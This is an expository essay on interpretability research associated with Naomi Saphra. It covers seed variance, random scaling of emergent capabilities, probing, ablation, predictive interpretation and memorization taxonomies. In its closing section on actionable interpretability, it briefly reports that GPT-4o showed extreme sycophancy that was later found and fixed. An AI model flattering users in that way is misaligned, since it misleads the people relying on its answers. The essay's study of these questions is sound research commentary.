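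$$TV=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}|\text{Acc}_t-\text{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

A run that goes from 10% to 70% and back to 30% has an average change of 50 percentage points. Across five mixtures, every stable run ended at about 0% or 100%, and unstable runs often ended in between. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was perfect throughout, so it didn't reveal these differences.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" use different words but have the same syntax tree. The team kept the number of examples fixed and varied the number of distinct trees among the center-embedded statements. With fewer than 5 trees, models were stable but memorized, applying the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training became unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. So the finding that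 stable runs always follow a general rule holds only when the data are varied enough to make memorization difficult.

Variety doesn't ensure that the model learns the correct rule, either. When 99% of the copied statements were of the simpler kind, adding variety to the remaining 1% made models settle on the linear rule. The experiments used tiny models and an artificial grammar, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger models.

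Two other lines of Saphra's work provide evidence that varied data matters, though they are less relevant to differences between seeds. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, trained models to answer questions about images while withholding one combination of attributes, such as "rubber cylinder". More examples didn't close the performance gap between familiar and withheld combinations, but the gap nearly vanished when the attributes involved had at least 16 possible combinations.

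In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300. The models played at a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose their most probable move. Choosing this way works like a majority vote among the players, so it helps only if they make different mistakes. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

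### Emergence or mirage

If a run can end with either of two rules, chance also complicates the debate about emergent capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that small models lack some abilities that appear abruptly beyond a certain size. The best argument for this is that some procedures may need more capacity than a small network has. If so, even unlimited data about smaller models would not reveal the ability in advance.

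Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, however, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps are a "mirage" produced by the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its accuracy on each token is $p$ and errors are independent, it gets $p^{10}$ of the answers right. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so it rises sharply even though accuracy on each token improves in equal steps. A continuous metric, such as the loss on each token, would show steady progress.

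This objection explains many jumps. But *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schaeffer's team itself found that 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed abrupt under better metrics. The paper, which Saphra co-wrote, offers another explanation. Researchers usually train one model of each size, or average a few, so they can't tell whether increasing the size changes what models can do or how often they learn to do it.

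### Random scaling

In their main experiment, they trained transformers of various sizes on addition problems of up to length 35 and tested them at length 40, so the models had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. They trained each size with 200 seeds. The smallest models all failed. At many of the larger sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low.

An invented example shows how this can look like emergence. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 10%. At one model size, 40% of runs succeed, and at the next larger size, 60% do.

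| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 60% |
| Mean score | 42% | 58% |
| Most common score | 10% | 90% |

The mean score rises by 16 points, while the most common score rises by 80. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like emergence. The chance of seeing the reverse is 16%, and the chance of seeing no change is 48%.

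The real results were similar. As models got larger, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. On a related counting task, one seed gave a smooth curve across sizes and another gave a sudden jump. Giving models of different sizes the same seed doesn't make their initial weights correspond, so each point on such a curve is a separate random draw. Over some range, making the counting models wider lowered their average score because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

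Part of the change was abrupt, however. In the addition task, a group of highly successful runs appeared once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. In the counting task, no model with a single layer handled longer sequences, however wide it was. Zhao and colleagues take these points to be the minimum capacity for the skill. This supports the existence of a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than a plot of typical runs would suggest.

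To test the mirage explanation, they replaced pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous measure. They took the highest loss on any token in each answer, then averaged over answers. The two peaks remained, which rules out a hard cut-off as the cause. But the measure still magnifies rare failures because it uses only the worst token in each answer.

Their language-model experiment is more convincing on this point because it uses ordinary loss. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. According to the main text, they did 80 runs for each data mixture, but an appendix gives the number as 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

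When exam questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above, and at more than 20%, all of them reached roughly 25% or better. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%. In the 10% mixture, the distribution of loss on exam questions across runs also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, $p<0.001$), while the distribution of ordinary training loss had only one.

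Random guessing scores 25% on this exam, so the split is mainly between models that had relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer and models that hadn't. This is good evidence that a skill can be all-or-nothing, but it doesn't show that models acquire knowledge or reasoning the same way.

The team also returned to the unicorn sentences, using 80 seeds. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%. But the average score itself jumped from near 0% to about 80% when center-embedded sentences reached 10% of the copied statements, so a gradual change in the odds can't account for every jump.

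### The NYU follow-up

The Qwen experiment leaves open whether the same randomness occurs in ordinary pretraining. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed. Within a run, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, so pass-or-fail scoring doesn't explain the jump.

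Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause. They took the last checkpoint before a model learned a task and replaced the attention patterns of some heads with those from the next checkpoint, without changing any weights. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. In the repetition task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both. The rest of the earlier model evidently already worked well enough to use these patterns. Chen and colleagues' experiments on syntactic attention in BERT also suggested that an attention pattern can hold back a later ability.

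The team chose the heads by their effect on the prompt, which may inflate the result somewhat. But experiments on artificial data, where the team knew the correct attention pattern, support the same conclusion. Longer inputs kept the models stuck for longer, and nudging attention toward the correct pattern let them learn almost immediately. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. That would explain why larger models succeed more often, although the team studied only simple tasks in language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

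The main limitation of the random-scaling account is that nobody has trained a large model enough times to test it. All the Qwen runs of a given size started from the same pretrained lower layers and were relearning a skill that the original model had, so full pretraining might produce more or less variation. The Pythia models went through full pretraining, but ten seeds are too few to establish that the distribution of results has two peaks. In the invented example above, a researcher would need nearly 100 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Zhao and colleagues used small and partly reinitialized models because that many full runs of a large model would be too expensive.

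## What an interpretability claim can justify

Few researchers can train a model a hundred times, so most interpretability claims are based on one finished network and what somebody noticed inside it. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of a neuron that activates when a model is about to produce French. This observation supports the claim that the neuron's activation and French output occur together in that model, on the text somebody tried. It doesn't show that the model needs the neuron to write French, or that another training run would produce a similar neuron.

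### Probes

A successful probe shows that a network's internal states contain some information, such as each word's part of speech, but they nearly always contain it. BERT's representation of a sentence contains roughly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, so a powerful enough probe can succeed by working out the grammar on its own. Researchers usually tried to prevent this by keeping the probe simple.

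*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that simplicity alone is no better a guide. The simplest probes favour one-hot vectors, which identify each word but contain no information about its context. Such probes can do little more than look up a word's usual part of speech, and a dictionary lookup gets 86% of English labels right.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity, which they measured in several ways, including how well a probe could memorize shuffled labels. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the area under the frontier is the representation's score. When the probes predicted part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, BERT did worse under one of the complexity measures than one-hot vectors and fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every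 sentence. This was true at every level of complexity. The researchers attributed this to the task being too easy. When the probe had to recover a sentence's whole grammatical tree, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40, although fastText stayed slightly ahead in Marathi. Rejecting a task because its answer looks implausible is somewhat circular, but the dictionary result is independent evidence that the task was poor.

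Saphra also helped test the common assumption that probes should be linear. An earlier "structural probe" by Hewitt and Manning learned a matrix $B$ that made the distance between two words' vectors, $\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert$, match the number of steps between the words in the tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced this distance with

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2=2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

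which grows at first and then levels off. The number of parameters stays the same. The new probe recovered more of the tree's links in all six languages they tried, with a rise from 58% to 63% in English and from 49% to 57% in Tamil. It was the best at ranking distances across the whole sentence in only two languages, probably because it barely distinguishes far from very far. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found that this kind of probe beat the linear one on BERT.

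So a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that information is missing. But two probes with the same number of parameters aren't necessarily equally simple, and detecting information with either one doesn't show that BERT uses it.

### Interventions after and during training

To find out what a model uses, researchers usually ablate part of it, which means switching it off or flattening its activity. If the model then gets worse at French, the part matters to this network on these inputs. Saphra warns in the Quanta interview that it may matter only because it interacts strongly with everything else. Ablation can also miss a part that matters, because if several neurons do the same job, removing one may have no effect.

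Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out a further limit. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that developed with it in place, so it can't show whether the network had to learn that neuron at all. They tested this by intervening during training, in what appears to be the selective-neuron experiment that Saphra described to Quanta. They measured each unit's selectivity as

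$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for its favourite class of image and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then added the network's average selectivity to the loss, as either a penalty or a reward.

Penalizing selectivity raised the accuracy of one network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, by more than 2%. In another, trained on CIFAR10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. The researchers also checked that the selectivity hadn't just moved into linear combinations of units.

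This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly selective neurons. Saphra's remark that performance "actually improves" without them fits the first network better than the second. The experiment also doesn't show that the neurons are vestigial, because the penalty was in effect throughout training. Leavitt later worked with Saphra on the BERT experiment that used the same technique to suppress syntactic attention.

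### Correlations across seeds

With enough training runs, a researcher can check whether networks with a certain structure behave differently, without intervening on any of them. Saphra told Quanta that if the structure and the behavior go together across many random initializations, with everything else controlled, "it's likely that they're actually linked". This doesn't show that one causes the other, because something else that varies with the seed could produce both. A missing correlation doesn't rule out a causal role either. Syntactic attention didn't track grammatical ability across the MultiBERTs, yet suppressing it during training damaged grammar.

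### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

Saphra seems to have had in mind *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). It goes further, arguing that an interpretation should be judged by whether it predicts what a model does with unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. On the training data, a model could succeed by checking either that a string had equally many opening and closing brackets or that they were properly nested. The out-of-distribution test used strings such as `())(`, which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data, but the models differed in how they labeled the test strings.

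A string breaks the nesting rule wherever the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, as at the third bracket of `())(`. Some attention heads distinguished these positions from the rest by attending more to one kind than the other. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. They looked for such heads using only ordinary data.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the test, but only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. The team also made predictions for held-out models and scored them by how often a nesting model ranked above a non-nesting one, where guessing gives 0.50. Predictions based on the heads scored 0.85, while those based on each model's depth, width and weight decay (a pressure to keep weights small) scored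 0.95. Looking inside the models was more useful than knowing their settings when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had never seen. In that test, predictions from the heads scored 0.73 and those from the settings scored 0.54.

A second test, on 79 models trained on the question-formation task, gave a weaker result. Among the models with the relevant head, 76% generalized hierarchically. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models did, so the rate among models with the head was only about nine percentage points above the overall rate.

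The team then made the attention of every head in the bracket models uniform. Models whose heads had attended to violations followed the nesting rule less, as one would expect. But models with "sign-matching" heads, which had attended to the other positions on the test strings, followed it more. Both kinds of head were more common in models that followed the rule, so sign-matching heads seemed to suppress the rule even though their presence predicted it.

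That result appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads on ordinary data, as they had for their main predictions, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both kinds. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the test. In the question-formation models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing. In an appendix, they call the bracket result "a proof of existence", which seems right. A pattern can predict a rule without implementing it, but the evidence that predictive patterns suppress the rule comes from one artificial task.

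The study's results count more against ablation than against correlation. Flattening all attention lowered accuracy on ordinary data by only 0.6% on average but often changed behaviour on the test a great deal, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who ran the ablation only on ordinary data would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues also report one of the better candidates for a vestigial feature. Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay judged the test strings by their first bracket, a rule that would have failed on ordinary data. Other one-layer models seemed to use the same rule temporarily during training, but none of those trained with weight decay ended up with it. Li and colleagues suggest that an early circuit survived because it didn't hurt performance on the training data. They haven't located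 the circuit, so this is still a hypothesis.

This is a change of emphasis for Saphra, who wrote in her creationism essay that causal claims need interventions and told Quanta that one should ask, "Is this actually causally linked?" The two positions are compatible if they apply to different kinds of claims. Li and colleagues say their goal is prediction, and they compare their method to the genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. A correlation can help someone decide which model to distrust, but repairing the model requires knowing what the structure does. The correlation also may not carry over to a different population of models, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 gives some idea of how much it can weaken.

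### Predicting errors from angles

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, apply the same standard to real language models. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of their vectors must overlap. Saphra and her co-authors on this paper expected models to fail when they have to combine concepts whose vectors overlap a lot. For a set of $n$ concept vectors $a_1,\dots,a_n$, they computed

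$$CI=\max_i\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\lvert\cos(a_i,a_j)\rvert$$

Two vectors at right angles score 0, and two at 60 degrees score 0.25.

One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The team took one vector from "author of *1984*" and another from "birth year of George Orwell", and kept only questions whose separate parts the model could answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the combined questions fell steadily as the overlap between the two vectors rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. Two larger models showed similar results. In another test, the overlap between a fact's vector in English and the directions typical of a second language predicted which facts the model would get wrong in that language. These predictions beat the baseline in every case except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model stores some facts directly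 in Chinese.

This is more practical than the bracket study, since a developer could use the scores to decide which test questions to write. It still needs some test questions first, because the team used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to measure. A correlation across groups also makes single questions look more predictable than they are. It is less certain that the overlap *causes* the errors. In small models trained on artificial commands, the team ruled out some other explanations, such as how often concepts occurred together, but that is harder to do for Llama.

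### A taxonomy judged by prediction

Saphra has used prediction to test categories as well as structures. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages that Pythia models had memorized, meaning that a model given the first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. They classify a memorized passage as recitation if it has at least six copies in the training data, reconstruction if it follows a simple template such as a rising sequence of numbers, and recollection if neither applies. Recollection grew from 4.5% of memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest.

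The three categories could be arbitrary, so the team tested whether they helped predict which passages a language model memorizes. The team fitted a separate statistical model to each category and compared these with a single model for all passages and with three models based on an automatically chosen split. The team's categories gave more accurate predictions overall, though with low precision on recollection. They also revealed differences that an average would hide. For example, duplication makes a rare passage more likely to be memorized, but extra copies hardly matter beyond five. The automatic split was a fairly weak baseline because the search could only divide each feature at its quartiles.

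Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested the taxonomy in a different way. They trained image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from Pythia's attention weights. On the worst-identified category, the networks scored 65% with the original taxonomy and 89% with a simpler one that separates passages the model can largely guess from those it recalls. Fewer categories make the task easier, but the best simpler scheme still scored well above the best four-way one after an adjustment for chance. Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a distinct mechanism. A category could help with prediction without having its own attention pattern, but recollection did poorly on both tests, so it is the part of the taxonomy to trust least.

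### The case for analysing only the finished model

Adversarial concept search needs no checkpoints and no second training run, which counts against the view that interpretability depends on training history. People use the finished model, so if an auditor wants to know whether it will leak private data, an account of training step 20,000 is at best indirect evidence. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and retraining a large model a hundred times is infeasible, so a method that requires either is no use for the models that matter most. Anthropic has already used finished-model analysis in a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which it examined the model's internal activations.

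Saphra concedes the practical point, and told Quanta that access is one of the biggest hurdles in her work. But she argues that people draw more conclusions from a finished model than it supports. If a structure and an ability appear together during training, or vary together across runs, the evidence that they are connected is much stronger.

Her reply works against general claims, such as the claim that language models need syntactic attention, because evidence from one network can't support a claim about networks in general. It is weaker against the auditor, who makes a claim about one set of weights and can test predictions on that model directly. Training history may suggest what to look for, but the auditor doesn't strictly need it.

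### What "mechanistic" means

Part of the disagreement over evidence comes from vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- In the narrow technical sense, it means explaining a network through causal mechanisms between its input and output.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it means work by a particular community.
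- In the broad cultural sense, it means all interpretability research, especially on language models.

By the first definition, a study that only correlates attention with behaviour isn't mechanistic. By the second it is.

They trace the confusion to two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were analysing the grammar inside neural networks by 2016 and started a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he worked on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a classification. The difference was real in computer vision, but when his group and others turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already using probes, attention analysis and causal tests on neurons, and complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. The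 newcomers mostly published on forums such as LessWrong, where many NLP researchers didn't see their work. The labels became hard to defend. For example, one popular guide counted activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but didn't count the paper it credited with the technique.

*Mechanistic?* describes many of the newcomers as AI safety researchers, often drawn in by arguments that language models pose an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. It credits these researchers with the field's new popularity and notes that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants. It reports that some people concerned about catastrophic risk doubt the value of this research, and that funding could disappear if their view prevailed. The paper doesn't judge the arguments about risk. It ends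 by calling for the two communities to connect, because both want to understand the tools they use.

Some of that has happened. Saphra and Wiegreffe later wrote a position paper with Fazl Barez and Mor Geva, who helped organize a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. But the ambiguity remains. Lu and colleagues cite *Mechanistic?* when they say that researchers usually validate a hypothesis by predicting how a model will respond to an intervention, which is close to the narrow technical sense. They then offer their own work as an alternative.

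### Measurement and use

In her work on evaluation, Saphra also judges a test by what it predicts. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which she wrote with Fleisig, Cho and Lopez, compares current language models with the huge n-gram models that changed machine translation from 2005, and argues that realistic evaluation is still an open problem. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), Saxon, Saphra and colleagues object that models reach top scores on fixed benchmarks, but those scores don't show how the models will perform in use. They call for a discipline of "model metrology" to build tests that predict that performance.

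In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research partly by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. They also want comparisons with ordinary alternatives, and cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

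David Bau has argued for curiosity-driven work out of concern that this standard would leave too little support for research whose use nobody can foresee. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want a way to judge research and don't expect every study to be useful immediately. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, partly agrees with Bau. He is wary of dismissing any area, since people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and he likes the field's "creative, chaotic" habits. But he wants more concrete successes in improving models. He says he can't yet point to a success in safety, and notes that people found and fixed GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy without, as far as the public knows, analyzing its circuits.

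Saphra's own research meets this standard only in part. Her methods for faster training specify an action and test it, while the bracket study is a demonstration on toy models. Orgad and colleagues still list that study among work that could inform deployment, for example by showing when to send a question to a different system. For changes to a model's output, they ask for more, including evidence from interventions that the explanation correctly identifies the responsible parts of the model.
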